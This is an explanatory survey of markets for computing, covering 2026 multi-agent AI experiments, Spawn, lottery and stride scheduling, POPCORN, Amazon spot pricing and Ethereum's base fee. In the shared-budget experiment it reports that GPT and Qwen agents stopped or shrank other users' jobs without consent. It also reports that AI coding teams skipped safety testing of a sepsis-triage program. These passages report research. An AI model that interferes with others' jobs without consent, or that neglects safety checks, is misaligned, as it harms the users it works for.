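*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which safety was the neglected public good. The experiments compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same Claude model. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each with one module to write. The task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep costs to 1,000 dollars or less per patient. No program could do both, because treatment cost 4,000 dollars and discharge cost 500. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among 100 test patients would cost at least 1,445 dollars per patient.

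The teams' programs caught far fewer cases than the single agents' programs with three of the five models. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

The agents had no conflicting interests, so this is close to the situation Hogg described. Compared with single agents, the Mythos Preview teams tested the complete program less often, found its failures less often, and were less likely to try to fix the failures they found. Agents tended to stay within their own modules even when they saw a problem they would have dealt with if working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from the psychology of bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help.

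They then tried several changes to the team and estimated how much of each improvement came from more testing, discovery and repair:

| Compared with the ordinary team | Extra cases caught (percentage points) | Left after adjusting for testing, discovery and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| One coder in charge of safety | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
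| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead had authority to change any module. The specification hardly affected testing, but it seems to have made agents more cautious in their own modules. The gain from group chat was too uncertain to count on, and code review did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. One weakness is that the model that labelled behaviours in the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support each one with a quotation.

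Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in another task, in which a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation. The combined remedy again worked best, but Opus 4.7 was the only model for which testing, discovery and repair consistently explained part of the gap.

Charging the coders for processor time would not have produced the missing tests and might have discouraged testing. A bonus for a safe program could have produced the tests, but someone would have had to test the whole program to decide whether to pay it.

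### Agents with different users

In the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, agents working for teams of 4 to 16 researchers drew on one overnight allowance of tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one scenario, four users shared 100 million tokens for jobs that needed 288 million. Larger teams scored worse, and this was most strongly associated with using tokens on work they did not finish.

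No agent owned a share of the allowance, and any agent could stop another's jobs. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, perhaps because it freed tokens for more valuable jobs. Secure ownership alone would have protected the users who lost out, but it might have lowered the total score. In an agoric system, an agent with an urgent job could have paid another for its tokens. The experiment had no prices or tradable quotas, so it didn't test whether that would have worked.

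Two further tests involved a different kind of shared resource. In one, four programmers' agents had to get their fixes tested and merged before a software release, with too little time for all of them. In the other, agents for urgent patients had to find places in a clinic's full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

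| Shared resource | One agent for all users | One agent per user | One agent per user, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token allowance | 64 | 30 | Better than one agent for all, with 4 or 8 users |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 97 |
| Clinic calendar | 84 | 71 | 95 |

Each remedy addressed a different cause. For the token allowance, the remedy was a leader that ranked jobs by value. For the software release, the agents needed to know the release manager's priorities, and Opus 5 teams with that information did about as well without a leader. The clinic agents had been booking urgent patients on later days instead of displacing routine appointments. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, use information from other callers and book before ending the call fixed most of this. But Paliskara and colleagues gave those instructions to the teams, so the results don't show that a team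 is better than a single agent with equally good instructions.

Communication did not reliably help. Without messages, the Opus 5 teams' score for the token allowance fell from 30 to 7 per cent. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, teams scored 81 per cent without messages and 70 per cent with them in directly comparable runs.

Timing was part of the problem when personal assistants placed group orders and bookings. One user in each group had a special request. In 94 to 99 per cent of runs, the request had gone to the agent that completed the order, but in only 47 to 67 per cent did that agent have it in view when it ordered. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs without any change, 46 per cent honoured the request. This rose to 73 per cent with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, but to just 47 per cent when only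 a leader could check out, so a coordinator can't make up for a message that arrives too late.

### Rules, contracts and prices

A resource that renews itself can support its users indefinitely if they leave enough to regrow. Suppose a lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish and the remaining stock doubles each month. If the lake starts full, five agents can each take 10 tonnes a month and it will refill every time. If they each take 15, the stock falls to 25 tonnes and regrows to only 50, and they can empty the lake the next month. An agent that holds back gains little if the others don't. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that don't hold back quickly take more than those that do, and concludes that a shared framework has to enforce the limits.

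Agents can sometimes write those limits themselves. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) reports an experiment in which five language-model agents governed a fishery by proposing and voting on rules, which the software then carried out. Self-government raised the whole-group survival rate by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five.

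*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest test of payments, a set of games played by six language models. In one game, three players each have one unit to keep or contribute. Contributions grow by half, and all three players share the result equally. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 1.5, but a player who keeps its unit while the others contribute gets 2. Without further rules, the models consistently chose the selfish option in this game and three other dilemmas.

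Tewolde and colleagues then let the models agree on contracts that moved payments between players according to what each did. In the three-player game, a player always earns 0.5 more by keeping their unit than by contributing it. A contract that charges 0.6 for keeping it, and gives the money to the other players, therefore makes contributing the better choice whatever the others do. Contracts and mediators were the two most effective remedies. Players could let a mediator decide for them, knowing its plan in advance. For example, it might contribute on their behalf only if all three had joined. Repeated play supported much less cooperation when agents kept changing partners.

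Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the more successful models became more common. Under the contracts and other remedies, this selection increased cooperation, which supports Miller and Drexler's view that competition can favour useful behaviour under the right rules. But the players could see exactly what each action was worth, and a contract could name the action it rewarded. In the sepsis task, someone would have had to discover that the program was missing patients before writing such a contract.

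Prices also might not help if identical agents all respond to them in the same way. In the two-server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues point out that an agent joining eight others at server A had a two-in-three chance of finishing its job, while one that chose the idle server B was certain to finish. A lower price at B would have made it even more attractive, but if all nine agents had moved there, B would have completed two jobs and A none.

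## What happened when researchers built a market for computer time?

The market mostly worked. Spawn, the Xerox system that sold time on idle workstations, divided that time among competing programs roughly in proportion to their money, and its average prices were fairly steady. But when Spawn's designers, Carl Waldspurger and colleagues, examined a single auction, they found that the price kept swinging even though supply and demand stayed the same. Waldspurger's later schedulers kept the idea of funding but dropped the auctions.

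### How Spawn sold time

Waldspurger had worked on the project for a master's thesis at MIT, *A distributed computational economy for utilizing idle resources* (1989). Unlike the earlier Enterprise scheduler, Spawn used prices. The owner of an idle workstation ran an auction program that sold the next slice of processor time. Slices lasted 60 seconds in most of the experiments on real machines. Each bid included a length of time, an amount of money and a short description of the task. Just before the current slice ended, the program sold the next one to the highest bidder for the amount of the second-highest bid, so a lone bidder paid nothing.

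Time slices had to be long enough to make starting a program worthwhile, but short enough that a returning owner did not wait long. A running task could keep the machine by paying the going price for another slice. Spawn needed this rule because it could not move a program to another machine or restart one it had stopped. A task that ran out of money therefore lost its unfinished work.

A typical buyer was a scientist with one large simulation that could run in many parts. The simulation's top-level manager received money at a steady rate and divided it among submanagers, which divided it again. They could split the money however they liked, but could not create any. Each manager used its share to bid for machines to run further parts. The simulation spread to more machines when prices were low and shrank when they rose. Parts of the same simulation could register as friendly so that they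 didn't drive up the price by bidding against each other.

System administrators decided how much money each user received, although users could also earn some by selling time on their own machines.

### Efficiency, prices and shares

The first test measured how much the market slowed computation. Waldspurger and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates an average from many independent random trials, on up to nine otherwise idle machines. With 60-second time slices, the simulation ran at 89.7 per cent of the speed that the same machines could have reached without Spawn. Doubling the slices to 120 seconds cut the loss from 10.3 to 7.6 per cent. These figures fit a fixed overhead of about 3 seconds per slice plus about 5 per cent of the running time. Spawn as built could therefore not have sold time by the second, although the researchers blamed most of the loss on detailed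 logging and a single file server that supplied all the programs.

Three simulations with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 then competed for six machines. Money entered the system at $0.06 per second, in an internal currency. If the simulations spent it as fast as they received it, each of the six auctions should have taken in $0.01 per second. The measured average was $0.0098. Larger networks, in which each machine communicated with only four others, gave similar results:

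| Network | Money entering per second | Predicted price per second | Measured price per second | Fluctuation in average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 workstations | $0.06 | $0.0100 | $0.0098 | 13% |
| 12 workstations | $0.06 | $0.0050 | $0.0049 | 14% |
| 64 simulated machines | $12 | $0.1875 | $0.1879 | 14% |

The close match between predicted and measured averages is weak evidence that the market worked well, because the match only requires that money not pile up unspent. The modest fluctuations are better evidence. But the two runs on real workstations lasted less than half an hour, or fewer than 30 slices per machine, which is too short to rule out rare bursts of instability like those Youssefmir and Huberman later found in simulations.

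Prices also responded to changes in demand. When a newcomer doubled the total funding on six machines, the average price doubled from $0.0033 to $0.0067 per second within a few time slices. Time on machines that were 1.4 times as fast as others sold for about 1.7 times as much, roughly 18 per cent more than their speed justified.

Programs received processor time roughly in proportion to their funding. On 36 simulated machines, three programs funded in the ratio 10:5:1 received time in the ratio 12.11:4.68:1. The best-funded program got 68 per cent of the time with 62.5 per cent of the money. On 64 simulated machines, programs funded in the ratio 3:2:1 received time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1.

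In another test, a high-priority task with 70 per cent of the total funding joined two others on six real machines. It waited 155 seconds for its first slice of computer time, whereas a conventional priority scheduler could have started it at once. It then received about 60 per cent of the machines' time until shortly after its funding ended.

All these programs ran the same kind of simulation, and the researchers chose how much money each received. The tests show that Spawn could allocate computer time according to a ranking people had already chosen. Miller and Drexler had claimed that markets could use prices to find out which tasks should get the machines, but the tests don't show this.

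### Why distant machines had different prices

In the larger networks, a program could bid only on nearby machines. When managers split their money equally among their subtasks, some regions became persistently more expensive than others. An equal split leaves less money for subtasks further down. If each manager has two subtasks, for example, a subtask five levels down receives at most 1/32 of the program's income. The rich subtasks near the top tended to start close to one another and bid up local prices. The poorer ones also ended up together, on cheap machines too far away for the rich ones to bid on.

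Waldspurger and colleagues removed these persistent gaps by changing how managers spent their money. Instead of funding every subtask equally, each manager funded only the two that were running most cheaply. This directed more money to the cheap machines and raised their prices. The method needed no central controller, but it worked because the researchers had written all the managers.

Even with the new strategy, the market took longer to balance as the network grew. With 16 simulated machines, cumulative revenue varied by about 13 per cent across machines after 25 slices. With 64, it still varied by about 25 per cent after 50 slices. Waldspurger and colleagues blamed the limited flow of information and suggested that each machine could also contact a few distant machines at random.

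### An auction that never settled

Waldspurger and colleagues studied a single auction by giving three programs incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per round. Each program bid everything it had saved. The winner paid the second-highest bid and kept the rest. Over a long run, the price averaged $6, with a standard deviation of $1.14, but it kept moving between $3 and $8.

Working through the rounds by hand, from empty accounts, reproduces these figures if ties go to the program with the lower income. The price never settles, because the same 45 rounds repeat indefinitely. Here are six of them, where A receives $1 per round, B $2 and C $3:

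| A's bid | B's bid | C's bid | Winner | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $6 | $5 | A | $6 |
| $2 | $8 | $8 | B, after a tie | $8 |
| $3 | $2 | $11 | C | $3 |
| $4 | $4 | $11 | C | $4 |
| $5 | $6 | $10 | C | $6 |
| $6 | $8 | $7 | B | $7 |

The runner-up's savings determine the price. After A and B have won, they have little money left, so C can buy the next slice for $3 even though it bid $11. That leaves C with enough money to win the next two rounds.

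These swings also made the shares less fair. In the full cycle, C wins 24 rounds, B wins 14 and A wins 7, matching the 3.43:2:1 ratio that Waldspurger and colleagues measured. C pays $5.63 per slice on average, while A and B each pay $6.43. If ties instead go to the program with the higher income, the auction settles into a six-round cycle with prices of $5, $7, $5, $6, $7 and $6, and the shares are exactly 3:2:1. The standard deviation of the price also falls to $0.82, the lowest that the researchers reported for the tie-breaking rules they tried. The tie-breaking rule therefore affected both how much the price varied and how the machine was shared, although it had no economic purpose.

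These swings arise because programs save money between wins and then spend much of it at once, whereas the oscillations in Huberman and Hogg's equation depend on delayed information. Drexler and Miller's 1988 proposal for auctioning processor time also used bids that rose steadily, so the finding applied to their design too.

The programs bid their savings, so the price depended on which of them had won recently and gave no information about the value of their work. The usual argument for honest bidding in a second-price auction does not apply to this case.

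### From bids to tickets

The average price of $6 was the sum of the three incomes. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that a scheduler could skip the auction and divide the machine directly in proportion to income, giving A a sixth of the time, B a third and C a half. The price would then change only when funding changed. Proportional sharing would also avoid the messages an auction needs to collect bids and announce results. These messages add little overhead when a slice lasts a minute, but the overhead becomes significant as tasks get smaller.

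*Lottery Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1994) turned this idea into a scheduler. Each program holds tickets, and for each time slice the scheduler draws one at random and runs the program that holds it. Programs keep their tickets after using them. Waldspurger's subsequent thesis, *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (1995), compared a ticket to a constant income. A program can't save this income, so the cycle of saving and spending disappears, but the program also can't skip slices it hardly needs in order to outbid others for an urgent one.

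A lottery is fair only on average. A program with half the tickets should win 50 of 100 draws, but the standard deviation is 5, or 10 per cent of its expected wins. Over 10,000 draws, the standard deviation falls to 1 per cent. Programs with few tickets can also wait a long time. In one of Waldspurger's simulations, a program with one ticket out of 14 waited 135 time slices for its turn.

*Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger and Weihl, 1995) removed the randomness. Each program has a stride, which is inversely proportional to its tickets, and a running total that starts at its stride. For each slice, the scheduler runs the program with the lowest total, then adds that program's stride to its total. If programs A, B and C hold tickets in the ratio 3:2:1, their strides can be 2, 3 and 6. When ties go to the program with more tickets, they run in the repeating order A, B, A, A, B, C. Each program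 gets exactly its share every six slices, which happened in the auction only with the right tie rule.

With more programs, stride scheduling can be uneven for short periods. If one program has 50 tickets and 50 others have one each, the first can run 50 times in a row before any other gets a turn, although it should get only half the time. Waldspurger reduced this problem by grouping programs in a tree and applying the same method at each branch.

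### Dividing funds within a group

Waldspurger kept Spawn's funding tree in a later feature he called currencies. Suppose Alice has 3,000 of a system's basic tickets and Bob has 2,000. Alice issues 300 tickets in her own currency, each worth 10 basic tickets, and gives 200 to one task and 100 to another. Bob issues 100 tickets in his, each worth 20 basic tickets, and gives them all to one task. If he then issues another 100 for a second task, the value of each of his tickets falls to 10 basic tickets. His two tasks share his original 2,000 basic tickets, and Alice loses nothing. This closes the round-robin loophole that Gunther described.

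A program that is waiting for another to finish can also lend it tickets so that the other program runs sooner. If several programs are waiting, their loans add up.

Proportional sharing needs a different procedure for memory, which programs hold on to instead of using in turns. Waldspurger and Weihl, in *An Object-Oriented Framework for Modular Resource Management*, treated a program's tickets per unit of memory as its price. When a program needs more memory, the system takes a unit from the program with the lowest price. For instance, a program with 300 tickets and 100 units has a price of 3 tickets per unit, while one with 100 tickets and 50 units has a price of 2, so the second gives up a unit. Its price then rises, which makes it less likely to lose the next one. As in a market, memory moves to programs with higher prices, but the programs don't bid.

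Waldspurger and Weihl also considered selling tickets for real money. If a ticket expires after a fixed time, the buyer pays for the chance to compete for processor time, whether or not it uses any. If a ticket expires after a fixed amount of use, the buyer knows what each unit will cost, but not how quickly it will arrive.

### Proportional sharing in later system software

The first lottery scheduler was a prototype for Mach 3.0, a research operating system. Waldspurger and Weihl found that it had about the same overhead as Mach's standard scheduler. On the FreeBSD operating system, however, a simple lottery scheduler was less responsive than the standard one when interactive programs shared the machine with heavy computations. Interactive programs need little processor time but need it promptly, and a fixed share does not guarantee prompt access.

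Waldspurger later brought proportional sharing to VMware, a company whose software runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. VMware's ESX Server let administrators assign shares to each virtual computer and reclaimed memory using a version of the lowest-price rule. It also charged more for idle memory, so that a virtual computer with many shares could not keep memory it wasn't using.

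In 1996, Waldspurger and Weihl described a scheduling algorithm called EEVDF as optimal because it keeps every program within one slice of its proper share. It does this by making programs that are ahead of schedule wait. In 2023, Linux adopted a scheduler based on EEVDF as its default for ordinary programs. Linux programs have weights instead of money, and they don't bid or trade. The sharing rule that replaced Spawn's auction is now widely used, but this isn't evidence for markets, because an administrator or the operating system usually sets the weights.

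### Other computational markets of the 1990s

Spawn did not show how a market would cope with uncooperative users. Its real experiments used at most 12 machines, and every program bid as the researchers intended. Waldspurger and colleagues acknowledged that the system could not stop a malicious user from forging money or cheating other programs. Spawn also did not help a computation recover if a machine failed.

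Ferguson, Yemini and Nikolaou simulated a related market in 1988, with nine identical processors. Each job started with some money and paid for processor time and for moving between machines, while each processor tried to maximise its revenue. Waldspurger and colleagues report that this market distributed work as well as conventional methods, and often better. But they point out that the simulations gave jobs money arbitrarily, and that the earlier researchers did not examine how this affected individual jobs. In their own experiments with Spawn, they looked more closely at the link between a program's funding and the processor time it received.

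Michael Wellman applied markets to a wider range of problems through market-oriented programming, in which a programmer describes a problem in terms of goods, buyers and sellers, and the agents' responses to prices produce a solution. His group at the University of Michigan later applied markets to web caches, which store copies of popular pages closer to their readers. In *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity*, Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues multiplied the number of requests for a page by the value its server placed on each one. By this measure, a page with four requests worth 3 each deserves space before a page of the same size with ten requests worth 1 each.

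In simulations based on real request logs, the method usually delivered more value than the best conventional methods once it also gave less weight to old requests. But a server could gain space by exaggerating its values. Eggleston and colleagues therefore also studied auctions in which honest bids are the best strategy, and these did even better under some conditions. They acknowledged that no set of rules could meet every goal for the negotiations they studied. For example, economists had proved that no rules can always produce the most efficient outcome in such negotiations if participants pursue their own interests and are free to stay out.

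The Michigan group also combined bidding with lottery scheduling to decide which packet of data a congested network should send next. A packet's chance of being chosen was proportional to its bid, so low bidders would not wait forever, as they might if the highest bid always won. However, packets from the same message could arrive out of order.

POPCORN, built at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, came closest to a market among strangers. Regev and Nisan (1998) pointed out in *The POPCORN Market* that the owner of a computer on the Internet has no obvious reason to let it work on another person's problem. POPCORN paid owners in a currency called popcoins. An owner could sell processor time by opening a web page that ran small pieces of other people's programs. Some pages offered the owner a game or other content instead, and the page's publisher received the popcoins.

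A trusted central market matched buyers with sellers and kept the accounts. Traders could choose among three kinds of auction, including a repeated second-price auction like Spawn's. In another, the seller's asking price fell and the buyer's offer rose steadily until they met. If a seller starts at 10 popcoins and drops by 1 per second, and a buyer starts at 2 and rises by 1 per second, they trade at 6 popcoins after four seconds.

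Regev and Nisan noted that a second-price auction may lose its usual advantages when repeated, although they knew of no practical way for a program to exploit this in POPCORN. They showed that the auction produced the best allocation if everyone bid honestly and all the sellers were alike. But sellers on the Internet differed, and the auction picked them in order of arrival, so an expensive or slow computer could get work ahead of a better one.

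POPCORN ran for more than a year, but its operators did not exchange popcoins for dollars, so sellers had less reason to cheat than they would in a market with real money. They could still cheat, for example under one pricing method in which buyers paid for the number of operations their program used. POPCORN estimated this number with a test that ran on the seller's computer, so a seller who modified the browser could report more work than the computer had done.

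## Is computing now bought and sold as the agoric papers expected?

Computing is now bought and sold only partly as the agoric papers expected. Customers pay for much of their computing by use, as Miller and Drexler forecast in 1988. But they mostly pay prices that the seller posts in advance, and programs seldom bid against one another for a processor. Charging by use is separate from how the price is set. A cloud company can bill by the second at a price it fixed months ago, and an auction can sell a full year's use of a machine.

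### How programs were to rent a machine

*Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller's paper on processor time and memory, has the most detailed designs. In the obvious auction for a processor, which runs whichever process has bid the most, a process that bids too little never runs and so can't raise its bid. Drexler and Miller compared this to auctioning wake-up pills to a sleeping crowd.

In the agoric papers' escalator auction, a process chooses an opening bid and an escalator, which automatically raises the bid by a fixed amount for every time slice the process waits. The increase can be zero, for work that is worth doing only below a certain price. For each slice, the auction program runs the process with the highest bid and charges it the second-highest bid.

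Suppose one process always bids 7 on the stationary escalator. Two others start at zero, one rising by 3 per slice and the other by 1, and each returns to zero after it runs. The fixed bidder wins the first three slices. By the fourth, the fast riser has reached 9, so it runs and pays 7. The slow riser first runs in the ninth slice, when its bid reaches 8. If all processes start at zero on the fastest escalator, which was the suggested default, they take turns.

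Drexler and Miller listed several gaps in this design. They had no method for choosing the number and speed of the escalators, or the cap on opening bids that may be needed to stop newcomers from always jumping ahead. When prices fluctuate, processes with fast-rising bids also pay more than the average price, because their bids can win even at a peak. Drexler and Miller say a process should not be able to force a high price on a competitor without paying it itself, as it can in a second-price auction by bidding just below the competitor, but they do not show that escalators prevent this.

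The agoric papers proposed that landlords charge objects rent for the memory they occupy. A landlord accepts bids for space from the highest down until one doesn't fit, and everyone pays the rate offered in that rejected bid. An object earns its rent by charging the objects that refer to it, either for each use or as a retainer for staying available. The landlord evicts objects that can't pay, which replaces garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory that programs no longer need.

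Rent solves a problem that is difficult for ordinary garbage collectors. Suppose three objects on three companies' machines refer to one another in a loop, and nobody else uses them. Each machine holds an object that another machine still refers to, so none of the companies can tell that the loop is useless. Moving the objects onto one machine would reveal this, but a company may not want to send the contents of its object to a stranger. With rent, the objects can stay where they are. Suppose each has 10 units of money and pays 1 unit an hour in rent. The three can pay one another retainers, but the loop still loses 3 units an hour. After 10 hours the money is gone, and the landlords evict the objects.

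Retainers, however, create a public-goods problem. Suppose an object needs 12 units of rent and charges its four clients 3 each. If three of them connect through a middleman, the object has only two direct clients and charges each 6. The three then pay 2 each, while the fourth pays 6. Any client would also save money by leaving the others to pay the full rent.

Drexler and Miller proposed treating retainers as investments. The object would add a surcharge to each use and distribute the proceeds to clients in proportion to their past retainers. Setting the surcharge requires estimates of how often clients expect to use the object. If the object averaged those estimates, heavy users would overstate theirs to lower the surcharge, and light users would understate theirs to raise their dividends. The proposed formula was meant to reward accurate estimates, but a client with enough information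 about the others' errors could still gain by misreporting. The object could also keep dividends that it owed to clients.

Another weakness was that a landlord might evict an object that clients still needed, because the request for rent took too long to reach a client that could pay. An object that can't pay its rent alerts its clients, which alert their own clients until one of them pays. Objects could also understate their costs to attract clients, much as contractors bid low and then run over budget. Drexler and Miller planned to rely on trusted standard code, and accepted that the scheme's overhead was too high for small objects.

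Cloud companies charge rent for storage and eventually delete the data of customers who stop paying. But they bill the customer's account rather than the stored object, so a forgotten file can remain stored for years, paid for with money the customer earned elsewhere. Inside programs, conventional garbage collectors still reclaim unused memory.

### Payment by use

Miller and Drexler also wanted to change how people buy software. *Markets and Computation* argues that selling software by the copy discourages programmers from building on one another's work. If a simple new program contains five components that sell for $100 each, their owners will together want about $500 per copy, since somebody might buy the program just to get one component. Hardly anyone will pay that for occasional use. If each component costs a cent per use instead, the occasional user pays 5 cents. Users can also switch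 to a competitor more easily, because they have no large purchase to write off.

Charging by use requires protection against copying, and Miller and Drexler described two ways to provide it. A company could keep the valuable part of a program on its own guarded machines and give users only a front end. Or users could own "opaque boxes", sealed computers that receive encrypted software and decrypt it inside. The box would run the software and periodically report the royalties to an outside bank, but it would erase its decryption key if sensors detected a break-in.

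The first method is now common. Many programs run partly in a browser or phone app and partly on the developer's servers, although customers often pay a monthly subscription instead of paying per use. Companies that rent out servers charge by use more consistently. Abhishek (2012) described a fixed price per unit of time as the most common way to charge for servers.

Language models fit the forecast closely. Developers of commercial models usually keep them on remote servers and charge other programs for each token the model reads or writes. For example, at 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million written, a request costs 1.1 cents if the model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500. The developer posts these rates, and a program that needs an answer urgently can't normally outbid the others in the queue.

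The opaque box exists too. Some processors have sealed areas that their owner is not supposed to be able to read, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". These areas protect the customer from the company that owns the machine, whereas the box in the 1988 plan protected a software author from the user who owned the machine. They haven't produced a general market in software royalties.

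People do build programs from other people's components, as Miller and Drexler hoped. But they mostly use open-source components, which are free, so payment per use can't explain why the practice spread.

### Amazon's experiment with bids

Amazon ran the largest test of auctions for computer time. In December 2009 it began offering "spot instances", virtual servers running on capacity that other customers were not using. Customers bid the most they would pay per hour and kept the server as long as the spot price stayed below their bid. They all paid the spot price. Irwin, Shenoy and colleagues, in *The Price is (Not) Right*, call this the first large public system to allocate computing by dynamic prices, after decades of research. They report that spot instances typically cost 50 to 90 per cent less than ordinary servers.

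Amazon said that the price depended on supply and demand but did not publish its method. In *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013) tried to infer it from 64 price records, covering eight kinds of server in four regions with two operating systems. For each record, they worked out how often a given bid would have secured a server. Up to a certain price, this frequency rose in a straight line as the bid increased. If the line ran from 10 to 12 cents, for instance, a bid of 11 cents would have secured the server about half the time, and a bid of 12 cents nearly always.

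Independent customers were unlikely to produce such a pattern. As a fraction of the price of an ordinary server, the band was the same for different kinds of Linux server in three of the four regions, even though supply and demand differed. Customers also had little reason to bid inside the band, because a slightly higher bid would have prevented most interruptions.

Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded that Amazon usually set a hidden reserve price, below which it ignored bids, and moved it at random within the band. They reproduced the price changes with a simple rule that reversed about 70 per cent of the last change and then added a random amount. With the same settings, the rule fitted seven of the eight price records they had used to work it out. Agmon Ben-Yehuda later told DCD, a data-centre news site, that 98 per cent of the price records from the first two years were consistent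 with such an algorithm.

This evidence is indirect, but it seems stronger than the alternative explanations. The researchers suspected that Amazon usually had more spare servers than customers wanted, in which case the reserve price would set the spot price. Bids still mattered when servers were scarce, because Amazon's promise about interruptions tied the price to them. Suppose Amazon had three spare servers and the highest bids were 9, 7 and 5 cents, which made the price 5. If somebody then bid 8, the customer who had bid 5 would lose their server, so the price had to rise to 7. If an ordinary customer then took one of the three servers, the price had to rise to 8.

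Irwin and colleagues think the resulting price spikes probably led Amazon to end bidding in November 2017. Since then, spot prices have followed longer-term trends. Customers can still set a maximum price, but Amazon may take a server back even when the spot price is below that maximum. Irwin and colleagues plotted the price of one kind of server over three months after the change, and it hardly moved. Google and Microsoft were already selling interruptible servers at fixed prices.

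The change made spot servers simpler to use but removed some useful controls. Under the old system, a customer could reduce the risk of interruption by bidding more. If a job used many servers of the same kind, bidding the same amount for all of them ensured that they stopped together, so none sat idle waiting for the others. Customers could also use past prices to see how often a given bid would have failed, which they can't do when the price is steady.

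Amazon was the only seller throughout, and could raise the price by offering fewer servers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how a market with competing sellers would have worked. The cloud company Rackspace began auctioning servers openly in 2024. Rackspace's *History of Spot Instances* states that Amazon's change made Amazon's spot servers more expensive on average, though Rackspace benefits from that comparison.

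### Bids on packets

Drexler and Miller mentioned that packets of data could carry bids for space on a network. MacKie-Mason and Varian (1992), in *Some Economics of the Internet*, worked out how this might relieve congestion. Large universities at the time paid a flat fee, typically $30,000 to $35,000 a year for a fast connection, and could send as much as they liked. An extra packet cost almost nothing to carry while the network had room, but when the network was full it delayed other users' packets at no extra charge to its sender. Charging more at busy times of day would help only a little, because traffic came in unpredictable bursts.

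In MacKie-Mason and Varian's "smart market", each packet carries a bid, the most its sender would pay. Suppose a link has room for three packets and five arrive, with bids of 9, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The first three go through, and each sender pays 2, the highest losing bid. If the link has room for all five, the senders pay nothing. This extends the second-price auction to several identical items. MacKie-Mason and Varian cited Spawn as encouraging evidence for such auctions. Software would bid for users, with a low default for e-mail and a higher one for live sound, and users could override the default for an urgent message.

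To keep costs down, the network would record perhaps one packet in a thousand and bill from that sample. MacKie-Mason and Varian acknowledged that the Internet's protocols could not yet support the scheme and that its costs might outweigh its benefits. They also noted that budget officers like predictable prices.

The Internet never adopted congestion pricing. Home users still mostly pay a flat monthly fee for a given speed. Mobile companies often charge for data by the gigabyte, but at a posted rate that does not depend on congestion. When a link fills up, software on the sending computers responds to lost or delayed packets by sending data more slowly, without any payment.

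### Ethereum's self-adjusting fee

Ethereum, a blockchain on which anyone can run programs, comes closest to charging programs for computing as the agoric papers proposed. Many computers keep the same record, and the network adds a block of transactions to it every few seconds. Each step of a program uses a set amount of "gas", which is paid for by the sender of the transaction that runs the program. Each block has room for a limited amount of gas.

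Until August 2021, senders named a price per unit of gas and paid what they had bid. Drexler and Miller had rejected such first-price auctions in 1988, because they encourage bidders to guess what others will bid. Ethereum then introduced a base fee that every sender must pay and that the network destroys. Senders can add a tip for whoever assembles the block. After each block, a fixed rule updates the base fee:

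new fee = old fee × [1 + ⅛ × (gas used − target) / target]

The target is half of a full block, so a full block raises the fee by 12.5 per cent and an empty one lowers it by 12.5 per cent. The fee is a posted price, but a formula sets it from recent demand. Auctions continue alongside it. For example, trading bots bid for favourable positions within a block.

The fee can overshoot because it reacts to demand one block late. Suppose that, near the fee at which blocks are exactly half full, a 1 per cent increase in the fee cuts demand by ε per cent. The rule then multiplies any small error in the fee by 1 − ε/8 with each block. The error shrinks if ε is below 16, but if ε is above 16 it grows and changes sign with each block.

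Demand reacts that sharply only when many senders have nearly the same limit. Suppose that each block attracts enough transactions to fill it, that their senders' limits are spread evenly between 100 and 104, and that anyone who won't pay the current fee leaves. The resting fee is 102, where ε is 51. If the fee starts at 101, three quarters of the senders pay, and it jumps to 107.3. Nobody pays that, so the next block is empty and the fee falls to 93.9. Everyone pays that, so the next block is full and the fee rises to 105.6, and it never settles. If the limits were spread evenly between 0 and 204 instead, ε would be 1 at the resting fee, and the fee would move smoothly to 102. In this example, swings start once all the limits lie within about 6 per cent of the resting fee.

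In 2021, Stefanos Leonardos and colleagues proved that the fee settles if the rule's adjustments are small enough, and that larger ones can produce oscillation and chaos. Daniël Reijsbergen and colleagues examined the first month of real data and found that block sizes met the rule's target on average but swung widely, as the theory had predicted. Average use stays near the target even during violent swings. If every block were either full or empty, about 53 per cent of them would have to be full for the fee to stay within bounds, compared with a target of 50. The swings harm senders who can't predict the fee, and they make income less steady for those who assemble the blocks.

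This is a real market for computing in which delayed reactions cause persistent swings. Here a single seller's pricing rule overshoots, whereas in Huberman and Hogg's model the overshooting comes from many agents choosing between resources. In both cases, the swings are worse when buyers are similar. Agents that run on the same model and put the same value on a transaction would make demand respond more sharply to price.

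Drexler and Miller proposed that programs pay rent for storage. On Ethereum, a program instead pays once to store data, and the network then keeps it indefinitely, even if nobody uses it again.

### AI computing capacity in 2026

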